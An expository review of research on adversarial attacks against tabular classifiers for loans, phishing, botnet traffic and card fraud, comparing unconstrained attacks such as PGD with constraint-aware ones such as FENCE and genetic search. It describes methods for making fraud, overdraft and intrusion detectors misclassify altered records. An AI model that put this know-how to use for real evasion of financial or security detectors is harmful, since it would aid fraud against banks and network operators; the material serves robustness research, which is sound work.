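# How unconstrained attacks overstate the vulnerability of tabular classifiers

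## What makes a record valid, and how attacks on tabular classifiers are scored

A tabular classifier assigns a class to a record made of named columns. Banks use such models to score loan applications and screen card payments, and security teams use them to flag phishing addresses and botnet traffic. Fraudsters and some borrowers have a reason to alter their records, so researchers test the models by attacking them. They take a record that the model classifies correctly, change its values a little, and check whether the predicted class changes. Most of the attacks come from research on images, where almost any small change is possible. Many small changes to a tabular record are impossible because its columns depend on one another. An attack that ignores those dependencies can have a high success rate even if most of its successes are records that no applicant or computer could produce. Researchers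 disagree about how much they can learn about the model from such a rate.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the image network GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon by shifting its input values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints their illustration.

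The attacker uses the model to compute shifts that look like noise. Training a classifier involves a loss function, $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the model with parameters $\theta$ gives the input $x$ a class other than the correct one, $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on fixed data, while an attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, all in one step. They explained that such small moves suffice because their effects add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the moves shift the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs. An image has many thousands of inputs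 and a loan record has a few dozen, so, other things being equal, an attack on a loan record needs larger moves in each column.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version on which most later attacks build:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

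Here $x$ is the original input, $x^t$ the altered input after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes the attacker may make. In each round the attack computes the gradient at the current input, keeps only the signs, and moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the allowed set, the projection $\Pi$ moves it to the nearest allowed point. The next round starts from the resulting input. With a step of 0.04 and a limit of 0.1 on the change to each value, a value that keeps moving in the same direction has changed by 0.04 after one step and 0.08 after two. The third step would bring the change to 0.12, so the projection reduces it to 0.1.

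Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points inside the allowed set and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments used images and a very simple allowed set, a box around the original, whereas the allowed set for a tabular record is more complicated.

The perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$, limits how much an attack may change a record, and its meaning depends on the chosen distance. Under the maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$), no single column may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under the Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$), the square root of the summed squares of all the changes may not exceed $\epsilon$, so the attack can make one large change to a single column or smaller changes to many.

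Scaling matters just as much. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) rescales every column to run from 0 to 1 and allows a Euclidean change of 0.2 on loan data, where the two most distant possible points are 6.86 apart. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) standardises the numerical columns so that one unit is one standard deviation, and allows a change of 0.1 in each column under the maximum norm. Because the scaling and norms differ, success rates at these two budgets are not comparable, even though the numbers look close.

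### Why a small change to a row can leave nothing real

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* that, for images, a small enough budget keeps the picture in the class people would give it and also keeps it meaningful instead of random noise. Any grid of permitted brightness values is an image, so small changes to pixels cannot make it invalid.

The rows of a table describe real objects, such as websites, payments or traffic. A program $\varphi$ computes each row's columns from the object it describes. The literature calls the objects the problem space and the columns the feature space. Every row $\varphi(z)$ computed from a real object $z$ obeys the rules of its domain because the object exists. PGD edits the row directly, without changing the object, and its update formula does not ensure that $\varphi$ could have produced the edited row.

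*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing page that imitates Google. One column records whether the page's code uses the mailto function, and an unconstrained attack sets this yes-or-no value to 0.5. The altered row also has 100% of the page's links empty and 20% of them leading to other sites. No web page can have these properties, so the attacker has nothing to put online. A deployed system may also detect the contradiction. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a monitor that quarantines any input that breaks a rule and returns a rejection, which is the outcome a loan applicant would have used the attack to avoid.

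A domain constraint is a rule that every real record of a given kind obeys. A valid record satisfies all the constraints that a study checks. With $\Omega$ for the set of constraints and $\models$ for "satisfies", the changes open to an attacker shrink to

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ x + \delta \models \Omega\}$$

An unconstrained attack searches under the first condition alone.

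### Four kinds of constraint

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues use four kinds of constraint. Immutability marks the columns that the attacker cannot change. For example, a borrower can ask for a smaller loan but cannot edit a credit bureau's file. The other columns are the mutable features. Boundaries set a column's minimum and maximum values, so that a payment amount, for instance, stays above zero.

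Type constraints specify what kind of value a column can hold. Most models cannot take a word such as "Visa" as input, so programmers replace the card-network column with several yes/no columns, one per network, of which exactly one is 1 (one-hot encoding). PGD treats these columns as ordinary numbers, so its changes can break the encoding. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a card that becomes partly Visa and partly Mastercard. If the columns are coded 0 and 1 and the attack can change each by at most 0.1, it can never switch the card to another network, and any change it makes to those columns makes the record invalid.

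Feature relationships limit which values columns can take together. For example, a hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it, and a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

Unlike the other constraints, immutability concerns what the attacker can change rather than whether a record is possible. A loan application with a cleaner credit history than the applicant's is a possible record, but that applicant can't submit it. Zeng and colleagues therefore test the two separately.

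Simonetto and colleagues defined a small formal language in their 2021 framework so that a program can apply such rules. The language has comparisons between arithmetic expressions, membership in a list of values, "and", and "or". These can express conditional rules, since "if $a > 0$ then $b > 0$" is the same as "$a \le 0$ or $b > 0$". A rule can also refer to the record's values before the attack, so it can require, for example, that the number of network connections may rise but not fall.

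### A worked example: the loan instalment

The form of a relationship decides how easily a small change breaks it. An inequality usually leaves room: a hostname of 12 characters in an address of 60 can gain a letter without harm. An equation leaves none. The standard case in this literature is the formula for the monthly instalment $I$ on a loan of size $L$ at monthly interest rate $r$ over $T$ months:

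$$I = L \cdot \frac{r(1+r)^T}{(1+r)^T - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $10{,}000 \times 0.0143077 / 0.43077 \approx 332.14$, since $1.01^{36} \approx 1.43077$. An attack might lower the loan to 9,500, because the gradient shows that the model treats smaller loans as safer, but leave the instalment unchanged. The formula gives an instalment of 315.54 for the smaller loan, so the record is wrong by 16.60 a month and describes a loan that the lender could not have issued.

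If loan amounts range from 0 to 40,000 and the column is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a cut of 500 becomes 0.0125, a small fraction of a perturbation budget of 0.2. Even a cut of 50 leaves the instalment wrong by 1.66, far more than rounding to the nearest cent could explain.

With the loan changed to 9,500, another value in the record has to change too. A rate of about 1.3% a month would match the instalment of 332.14, but the lender sets the rate. A shorter term would have to be 33.9 months, which is not a whole number. The remaining option is to change the instalment to 315.54, which an attack will do only by luck or because its designer has built in the formula. The records that satisfy the equation form a thin surface in the feature space. PGD moves each column up or down by a fixed amount according to the sign of that column's gradient, and such a step almost always leaves the surface.

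### The main test beds

Much of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. In the table below, the figures for the first three come from Simonetto and colleagues and their follow-up papers, and those for the card data come from Zeng and colleagues. The column counts for LCLD and CTU-13 are the numbers of model inputs, while those for the card data are the numbers of columns before one-hot encoding.

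| Dataset | One row describes | Rows | Columns | Class of interest | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCLD | a Lending Club loan | 1,220,092 | 47 | 20% not repaid | 10 relationships, 19 immutable columns |
| URL | a web address | 11,430 | 63 | 50% phishing | 14 relationships |
| CTU-13 | network traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 0.7% botnet | 360 relationships, 324 immutable columns |
| CCFD | a card payment | 284,807 | 30 | 0.17% fraud | none |
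| IEEE-CIS | an online payment | 590,540 | 392 | 3.5% fraud | types, ranges |
| Sparkov | a simulated card payment | 1,296,675 | 11 | 0.6% fraud | types, ranges |

LCLD derives from records that the American lending platform Lending Club made public. The platform had approved every loan in the file, although the papers often speak of accepted and rejected requests. The model predicts whether the borrower repaid or the platform wrote the debt off, so the attacker is a borrower likely to default who wants to look like one who will repay. The instalment formula is one of the ten relationships. The 19 immutable columns are those under Lending Club's control, and the boundaries are the lowest and highest values in the training data.

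Versions of LCLD differ. *Tabular Bench* lists 28 columns and nine relationships in its main table, but 47 columns and ten relationships in its appendix (the 28 are probably the columns before one-hot encoding). Zeng and colleagues prepared their own version with 63 raw columns, which become 188 after encoding. Two papers' results on "LCLD" may therefore come from attacks on rather different records.

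The attack papers give the phishing data the wrong name. Simonetto and colleagues head their description "ISCX-URL2016", and the same heading recurs in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* and *Tabular Bench*, but the text beneath it describes a different collection, the 5,715 legitimate and 5,715 phishing addresses that Hannousse and Yahiouche (2020) assembled in *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection*. They drew the legitimate addresses from Alexa and Yandex and the phishing ones from the reporting services PhishTank and OpenPhish. For each address they computed 87 features from its text, the page's content and outside services such as search-engine indexes. The attack papers use 63 columns. Seven of their 14 rules are linear, like the hostname rule, and seven are conditional, such as the rule that an address containing "http" must also contain a slash.

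Ben-Tov and colleagues also attack phishing detectors, but they use a different dataset, which has 10,000 websites and 48 features, and keep only 10 of the features. *PhishGuard* (2024), a phishing detection study that uses several of these datasets, credits this one to Choon Lin Tan. It also lists a third dataset, from the UCI repository, with 11,055 cases and 30 features, which is easy to confuse with Hannousse and Yahiouche's because the two are similar in size.

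CTU-13 contains botnet and ordinary traffic from the network of CTU University. Alesia Chernikova and Alina Oprea turned the raw traffic into columns by totalling packets, bytes and durations for each commonly used port. Attacks on this data must follow many rules, most of them simple. For example, the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections, and no packet may exceed 1,500 bytes.

The three card-fraud datasets have few validity rules or none. To protect cardholders, the publishers of CCFD used principal component analysis to blend most of the original columns into abstract ones. Outsiders cannot tell which values are realistic, so Zeng and colleagues use CCFD as a control, because checking validity should change nothing when there are no rules to break. IEEE-CIS has rules for one-hot columns, such as card network and product code, and for amounts and counts, which cannot be negative.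 Sparkov adds ranges for city population and merchant location. None of the three has an equation like the instalment formula.

### Measuring success

The raw success rate is the share of attacked records whose classification the attack changes, whether or not the altered record is valid. The valid success rate is the share for which the attack finds a record that is both misclassified and valid. Simonetto and colleagues report these as M (misclassified) and C&M (constraints satisfied and misclassified), along with C, for records that satisfy the constraints and stay within budget. C&M can be far below both M and C because the same altered record has to pass both tests. For example, an attack might produce valid records for 60% of loans and misclassified records for 40%, but no record that is both.

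Robust accuracy is the share of records that the model still classifies correctly under attack. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* counts an invalid record as a failed attack, and therefore as a correct classification, but other papers handle invalid records differently.

Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 loans that went unpaid and the model identifies 700 of them. The attack goes to work on those 700. It flips 280, of which 14 are valid. The raw success rate is 40% and the valid success rate 2%. Robust accuracy is $(700 - 14)/1000$, or 68.6%, barely below the 70% that the model scored with no attack at all. Had the invalid records counted as successes, it would have been 42%. When the attack targets only correctly classified records, as here, the two measures are linked:

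$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{valid success rate})$$

All of these figures depend on which records are attacked. Simonetto and colleagues attack only records from the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing or botnet traffic. They use 4,000 sampled loans, 1,129 phishing addresses and 389 botnet records from CTU-13, where a single record changes the success rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide by the size of the whole test set, so their success rate also includes records that the model misclassified before the attack, as long as they stay misclassified. This adds at most a few points for detectors that are right about 95% of the time, but it would add many more for a loan model that misses three in ten defaults.

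Plain accuracy is nearly useless for card fraud, because a model that approved every payment in CCFD would be right 99.83% of the time and catch no fraud. Zeng and colleagues therefore report PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision (how many flagged payments are fraudulent) against recall (how many frauds the model flags). PR-AUC measures how badly an attack disrupts the model's ranking of payments, but not whether the altered payments could exist, so they also count the altered records that flip the model's prediction and pass every rule.

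A valid success rate depends on the attack as well as on the model. It can be measured by post-hoc filtering, which runs an unconstrained attack and then discards the invalid records, or by a constraint-aware attack, which applies the rules during its search. In the loan example, a constraint-aware attack would change the instalment to 315.54 as soon as it lowered the loan to 9,500, then test the corrected record on the model. Filtering would discard the record with the old instalment and count it as a failure.

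## The case that unconstrained attacks overstate vulnerability

An attack on a classifier is dangerous only if someone can carry it out. An attacker cannot do so with an invalid record. For example, no applicant could obtain a loan of 9,500 with the instalment of a loan of 10,000. If such a record did appear, a few lines of code could catch it before the model scored it. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) conclude in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* that adversarial examples a system can detect in this way "pose no risk".

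The check would also flag few honest users. Sheatsley and colleagues applied rules learned from training data to genuine records from the test data, and only 1.7% of network connections and 0.45% of websites broke any. An operator could have a person review those.

The weaker form of the case is that a raw success rate is too high because it includes invalid records, which pose no threat. The evidence for this is very good. A stronger claim, made by Sheatsley and colleagues, is that domains with constraints are naturally more robust than domains without them, such as images, because the constraints restrict the attacker. This is harder to establish, since one attack may fail to find a valid record that another would find, and a filtered result measures, in the words of Zeng and colleagues, the "filterability" of the attack.

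### Raw and valid success on four datasets

The starkest results come from the 2021 framework of Simonetto and colleagues, who ran PGD against two neural networks, one for LCLD loans and one for CTU-13 traffic. PGD could move a record by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2 in the loan data and 4.0 in the traffic data, where the two most distant possible points are 27.48 apart. It made the botnet detector misclassify all 389 botnet records, but none of the altered records was valid. On loans it succeeded for 888 of 4,000 records (22.20%), again with no valid ones. They say their PGD uses gradients only for the mutable features, so changes to frozen columns probably do not explain why no altered record was valid.

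Valid success on the loans dataset stayed at zero for every budget tested, up to 0.4. It also stayed at zero on both datasets regardless of the number of PGD steps.

Simonetto and colleagues also attacked random forests, which classify a record by combining the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the columns, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had designed an attack for single trees that works through these tests and changes column values until the tree predicts the other class. *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) extended it to forests by attacking one tree after another until the forest's decision changes.

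The forest experiments added the phishing addresses and a set of 17,584 Windows programs, half of them malicious. The Windows dataset has 24,222 columns, linked by seven relationships. For example, the number of imported functions flagged in separate columns cannot exceed the total in another column.

| Dataset | Model | Attack | Misclassified | Valid | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
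| LCLD | neural network | PGD | 22.20% | 0% | 0% |
| LCLD | neural network | PGD, then solver | 0% | 2.43% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | neural network | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | neural network | PGD, then solver | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| LCLD | random forest | Papernot | 11.86% | 0% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | random forest | Papernot | 13.02% | 79.36% | 0% |
| Malware | random forest | Papernot | 51.99% | 0% | 0% |
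| URL | random forest | Papernot | 11.25% | 84.23% | 8.50% |

The web addresses are the only exception to this pattern. The Papernot attack fooled the forest on 127 of 1,129 phishing addresses, and 96 of those altered records were valid, so about three quarters of the raw success was real by this test.

The two datasets on which the Papernot attack often produced valid records make an instructive pair. If validity had nothing to do with misclassification, about 9.5% of the phishing addresses would have ended up both valid and misclassified, which is close to the 8.50% observed. For the botnet traffic the same calculation gives about 10%, and the observed figure is zero. On that forest the attack succeeded only by breaking rules, or by making changes that were too large. (The validity column also requires a record to stay within the perturbation budget. PGD does so automatically, but the Papernot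 attack has no such limit, so some of its failures may be a matter of distance.)

### Why free movement breaks some rules and spares others

The differences between datasets follow largely from the shape of the rules. An equation among columns has the form $g(x) = 0$. For the loan instalment, $g$ is the recorded instalment minus the one that the formula gives. A small change $\delta$ keeps the equation true only if

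$$\sum_i \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i \approx 0$$

where each derivative measures how strongly a column affects $g$. PGD moves every column by the same rescaled amount, up or down, so these terms would have to cancel by coincidence.

An attack can change related columns in the right direction and still produce an invalid record. Suppose that loan amounts run from 0 to 40,000 and instalments from 0 to 1,600, that both columns are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and that PGD lowers both by 0.01. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months becomes a loan of 9,600, and its instalment drops from 332.14 to 316.14. The correct instalment for the new loan is 318.86, so the record is invalid.

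A smaller budget doesn't help, because the surface of records that satisfy the equation is just as thin close to the original record as far away. This fits the flat line at zero that Simonetto and colleagues found when they varied the budget on loan data.

Whether an attack breaks an inequality constraint depends on how far the original record is from the limit. If the rule is that a hostname can't be longer than the full address, and the attack leaves the address length at 60, it can raise a hostname length of 12 by up to 48 without breaking the rule. Under the CTU-13 rule that connections may not decrease, the original record is already at the limit, so any decrease breaks the rule. If PGD were equally likely to raise or lower each such column, the chance that it would lower none of 20 would be about one in a million.

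Many rules together exclude most changes, even when each rule is lenient. Suppose a change has a 99% chance of satisfying any one rule, independently of the others. It would satisfy all 14 relationships in the URL data 87% of the time, but all 360 in CTU-13 only 2.7% of the time. Real rules overlap, so the true figures will differ, but the share of allowed changes still falls quickly as rules are added.

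The violation rate depends on the attack as well as the rules, and more rules do not always mean more violations. The Papernot attack produced no valid malware records under seven relationships, but it kept 79.36% of botnet records valid under 360. PGD kept none of the botnet records valid. The difference is probably due to how many columns each attack changes. PGD can change all 432 mutable columns of a CTU-13 record at once, whereas a tree attack changes only the columns the trees split on, and a rule cannot break if none of its columns change.

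### Repairing the records afterwards

Simonetto and colleagues tried correcting PGD's output after the attack, using Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. For each record that PGD had pushed into the wrong class, Gurobi searched for a nearby record that obeyed every rule and stayed within the budget. On CTU-13 it found one for every botnet record, and the network recognised all the repaired records as botnet traffic. On LCLD it found one for only 2.43% of the loans, and the network classified all of those correctly too.

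Gurobi corrected the records using the rules but no information about the model. PGD had moved each record across the model's decision boundary, the line in feature space where the predicted class changes, by giving it column values that cannot occur together. Correcting those values moved the record back across. PGD's success against these two networks therefore depended on breaking the rules. If its attacks had been valid apart from a few incidental errors, some would have survived the correction.

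The result is weaker evidence about whether valid attacks exist, because Gurobi looked for the valid record closest to PGD's output without favoring records that the network misclassifies. Simonetto and colleagues concluded that an attack must account for the rules while it searches, and their own algorithm, MoEvA2, found valid, misclassified records against the same two networks.

### Network connections and phishing pages

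Sheatsley and colleagues asked both how often standard attacks break the rules and how much safer the model is when the attacker has to obey them. Their first dataset, NSL-KDD, has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records of network connections, each labeled as harmless or as one of four kinds of attack. They cut its 41 columns to 11, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70% but made it practical for a program to learn the rules from the data. Their second dataset was the collection of 10,000 websites that Ben-Tov and colleagues later used, which they cut to ten columns. The model for it was more than 94% accurate.

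PGD moved each continuous column by 0.01 per step for up to 35 steps, so a value could change by about a third of the column's range. It replaced one category with another, never with a mix of the two, so the rules it broke were relationships between columns. A typical rule is that only a TCP connection can carry TCP flags. Sheatsley and colleagues also kept every altered record within the range of values already seen for its class, so that an altered flood of malicious traffic, for example, would still count as one.

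When PGD ran for more than ten steps, at least 60% of the records it produced on both datasets broke a rule, and in the worst case 82% did. Sheatsley and colleagues then tried to repair the invalid records with a search that could alter up to a fifth of the columns. Many of the repaired records no longer fooled the model, and on the phishing data the repair restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

Sheatsley and colleagues reached that last figure by counting as correctly classified the roughly 40% of PGD's phishing records that the procedure could not repair. The procedure could change only a fifth of the ten columns, or two, so an attacker free to change three might have repaired some of these records. The restored accuracy therefore includes both records that no longer fooled the classifier once they were valid and records that the limited search could not repair.

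They also tried enforcing the rules at every step of the attack. In some cases this confined an input to a small region of the feature space. They compared such regions to "archipelagos" and the input spaces of unconstrained domains to "supercontinents". In one of their toy examples, SSH runs only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over either. An attack that changes one column at a time can get from SSH over TCP to NTP over UDP by passing through DNS, and every record on the way is valid. Without DNS, the two would be separate islands, and the attack would have to change both columns at once.

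The image of islands is the best argument for the stronger version of the position because it describes the domain rather than a particular attack. But Sheatsley and colleagues drew it from preliminary experiments and gave no figures for how small the islands are or how often one lies wholly on one side of the decision boundary. An attacker who can jump between islands also has more options than one who must move step by step.

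Their own attack limits what can be concluded from the 82%. It changes only the most influential column at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the repair procedure could fix almost all of those invalid records. Both attacks were tested on the same models, datasets and rules, so most of PGD's violations came from changing every column at once. Ben-Tov and colleagues later reached a valid success rate of 87.6% under the same kind of rules, where earlier attacks had reached at most 60.0%, and they dispute that such rules protect a model.

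### A bank's overdraft system

Ghamizi and colleagues studied the question on a system in use at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. When a payment would overdraw an account, a random forest of 500 trees either approves the overdraft or passes the request to an employee with a suggestion to reject it. The system had handled more than 400,000 requests over 30 months, and the forest was right about 80% of the time on test data. An attacker could influence 16 of the 46 columns in each request. Wrong approvals are the costly errors because no employee checks them before the money leaves.

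Ghamizi and colleagues tried three standard attacks: the forest version of the Papernot attack, PGD and CW2. CW2, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest change that succeeds. PGD and CW2 need gradients, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked that network instead. The raw success rates were 74.86% for Papernot, 17.30% for PGD and 80.00% for CW2. The valid success rate was zero for all three.

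Gentle attacks did no better than crude ones. PGD changed a request by an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 and CW2 by 0.37, while the Papernot attack averaged 10.64. If the columns run from 0 to 1, as the paper's definitions assume, no two possible requests are more than 6.8 apart, so at least some of the Papernot records had left the permitted ranges altogether. PGD's had moved very little and were just as invalid, which is what one would expect if the bank's rules include equations. (The paper mentions a debt rate computed from repayments and income as an example of the kind of dependency involved.)

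Ghamizi and colleagues also tested whether these attacks failed only because they didn't account for the rules that make a record valid. They used a Papernot attack that left the frozen columns unchanged, checked the range of each value as it changed it, and recalculated the columns that depended on others. On 4,000 rejected requests, the attack caused misclassification for 25.85% and produced valid records for 0.20%, but never did both for the same request.

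Ghamizi and colleagues' own attack was a genetic algorithm. It starts from 40 altered copies of a request, combines and mutates them over 10,000 generations, and keeps those that do best on four goals: fooling the forest, obeying the rules, staying close to the original and obtaining a large overdraft. It turned 17.2% of the 4,000 rejected requests into valid ones that the forest approved. For 8.45%, the overdraft also exceeded 1,000 currency units, the minimum they considered worth an attacker's effort.

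These figures put the bank's exposure between the two extremes. The raw rates of CW2 and Papernot are more than four times the genetic algorithm's 17.2%, so they overstated what even a purpose-built attack could do. The zeros understated the exposure. The 17.2% is a lower bound, since a better attack might succeed more often. The comparison is rough, because the standard attacks started from every correctly classified test request and the genetic algorithm only from rejected ones. A confidentiality agreement covers the columns and the constraints, so outsiders cannot check the rules, though the bank did verify many of the altered requests. After Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the forest on 4,000 of the successful requests, the same algorithm found no successful attacks in a fresh sample.

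### Data with only type rules

The position is weakest where the rules concern single values and no relationship links the columns. The newest paper in its favour uses such data. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) trained a tree-based model to detect network intrusions from four columns: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. They ran HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's predictions and follows the decision boundary by querying the model repeatedly. The unconstrained version changed the predicted class of 81.8% of 1,000 records. In the altered records, columns for the connection state, which can hold only 0 or 1, reached 247,739.

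Their evaluation tool, AURORA, reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%, and they conclude that ordinary tests may overestimate vulnerability. The 0.12% is not a valid success rate, however. It cannot be a count, since it would amount to 1.2 records out of 1,000. AURORA measures how far a typical altered record lies from its original and multiplies the whole success rate by a penalty. When the distance exceeds a threshold $T$ by more than $T$ itself, the multiplier is

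$$w = \frac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)}$$

where $x$ is the excess. Here $T$ was 4.03 and the typical distance 147.22, which gives a multiplier of about 1/700. The figure thus expresses how implausible the records were as a group, and it would have stayed above zero even if every one of them had been impossible.

Silva and colleagues then recovered much of the attack's success with a simple repair. They rounded the byte count to a whole number and kept only the highest-valued category in each group, much as Gurobi had corrected PGD's records. After the repair, 42.9% of the records still changed class, with no penalty. The records had no equations to satisfy, so the repair could leave most of the attack's changes intact. AURORA also scores each model's robustness out of 100, based on its most damaging attacks. The intrusion detector scored 73 under the discounted, unconstrained attacks and 13 under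 attacks that respect the types. Silva and colleagues warn that a user who tests with the wrong attacks may mistake a weak model for a robust one.

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), working on fraud detection at Sony, attacked a tree-based model of the German Credit data, which has 1,000 loan applications with 20 columns each. They treated the risky applications as frauds and targeted the 82 that the model caught in the test set. HopSkipJump and two similar attacks, used without modification from a software library, failed on all 82. These attacks stop once the risk score falls below 0.5, but the model flags everything above 0.192, so the failures had nothing to do with validity.

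With the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time. Of the values that HopSkipJump produced, 87.0% were impossible for their column, such as a negative count or a fraction in a yes-or-no field. The figure was 47.6% for the Boundary attack and 1.6% for ZOO. Cartella and colleagues then corrected impossible values at every step of the search, and later also froze the applicant's age, credit history, guarantors, and sex and marital status. All three attacks still succeeded on every application. In one case ZOO needed to change only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. HopSkipJump's success rate without these constraints was therefore an accurate estimate of its rate with them, even though most of the values it had produced were impossible.

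Success was easier in the experiment because Cartella and colleagues checked no relationships between columns and set no fixed limit on the size of the changes, though their attacks were designed to keep them small. Success was much rarer when they attacked a live fraud detection system, whose details they kept confidential. They used a substitute model to prepare 44 altered fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to the live system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six without a human check.

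## The case that constraint-aware attackers find the same weakness

An attack can have a valid success rate of zero because the model correctly classifies every valid record within the attacker's reach, or because the attack is bad at producing valid records. PGD, CW2 and the Papernot attack ignore the rules, so one would expect zeros from them even against a weak model. Researchers who build constraint-aware attacks think the second explanation is usually the right one. Their evidence is that many other attacks succeed against the same models under the same rules.

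The argument depends on an asymmetry between success and failure. One valid record that fools the model proves that the model has a weakness, whereas a failed search shows only that this particular search found nothing. For a given perturbation budget, let $v^*$ be the valid success rate of a perfect constraint-aware attack and $r^*$ the raw success rate of a perfect unconstrained one. An actual attack with a valid success rate of $v$ then satisfies

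$$v \le v^* \le r^*$$

The second inequality holds because an unconstrained attacker can make every change that a constrained one can. A measured $v$ of zero is compatible with a $v^*$ of 0% or of 100%.

### Three attacks on one model

Chernikova and Oprea (*FENCE*, 2019) ran an unusually clean comparison. Their neural network labels internet domains as malicious or benign from 89 columns that summarise a large company's traffic to each domain. An attacker can change 31 of these columns. Most of the rules the data must follow are arithmetic. For example, the average number of connections per computer must equal total connections divided by the number of computers. Chernikova and Oprea attacked 412 malicious domains that the network had classified correctly.

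An unconstrained attack by Carlini and Wagner, who also designed CW2, had a raw success rate of 98% within a Euclidean distance of 20, but its records broke the rules relating their columns. In one record, a single computer had made 15 connections to the domain. The attack raised the total to 233.56 and the average per computer to 59.94, although with one computer the two must be equal. Chernikova and Oprea then tried repairing such records by keeping the main value in each group of related columns and recalculating the rest. Only two of the 412 records still fooled the network, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a valid success rate of 0.5%. Chernikova and Oprea's own constraint-aware attack, FENCE, reached 98.3% at the same distance.

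FENCE sorts related columns into families and picks one representative column for each. At every step it finds the column with the largest gradient. If that column belongs to a family, FENCE changes the representative, recalculates the rest of the family, and halves the change until the record fits within the budget. The record therefore satisfies the rules after every step, so the next gradient is computed on a valid record. On average the attack changed only four columns. Even a version that chose its columns at random succeeded on 91.7% of the domains, so many valid records lie on the wrong side of the network's decision boundary.

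Some of these changes would be hard to make in practice. In one example, FENCE raised a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616 (presumably days), which would require an attacker to wait about nine years. Chernikova and Oprea point out that a tester can hold that feature fixed.

The comparison also qualifies the claim that the two kinds of attack find the same weakness. If the unconstrained attack's invalid records had been close to valid ones that fool the network, repairing them would have produced more than two successes. The network was weak against both attacks, but a tester could not have found the valid successes by repairing the invalid ones.

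### Network traffic

Chernikova and Oprea also attacked a botnet detector trained on their CTU-13 columns. The attacker controls an infected computer and can open extra connections. FENCE treats the columns for each port as a family. It picks a port, adds a fixed number of connections, and updates the port's totals, minimums and maximums for packets, bytes and duration to match.

At a distance of 16, FENCE succeeded on 99% of the botnet records. At distances above 10, successful attacks needed at most 12 new connections. In one example, the infected computer continues all its earlier activity while the attacker adds 12 connections on port 443, which ordinary encrypted web traffic uses, and sends packets of 1,292 bytes, below the limit of 1,500.

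The attack's effect depended heavily on its distance budget. Chernikova and Oprea measured the detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a random botnet record a higher risk score than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.98 without an attack and still 0.93 at a distance of 8, but it fell to 0.77 at 10 and to 0.12 at 12, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues later chose FENCE as their realistic attack on botnet detectors because they knew of no attack that edits the traffic itself (*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, 2022). They wrote only that FENCE "claims to be realistic".

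Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, tested whether rules make a domain safer. They attacked classifiers for two network-connection datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, and two image datasets. A program learned the rules for the network data by checking which column values occurred with each transport protocol in the training records.

Sheatsley and colleagues' attack changes the most influential column, resolves any conflict with the protocol, and repeats. For instance, if it switches a connection's service from TFTP, which runs over UDP, to FTP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and zeroes every column that TCP traffic cannot have. On one NSL-KDD model, it made at least 99% of the harmful connections in each class look harmless by changing about four of the 123 inputs. Success rates exceeded 95% on the network data and were comparable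 to those on images. They concluded that the rules did not protect these models.

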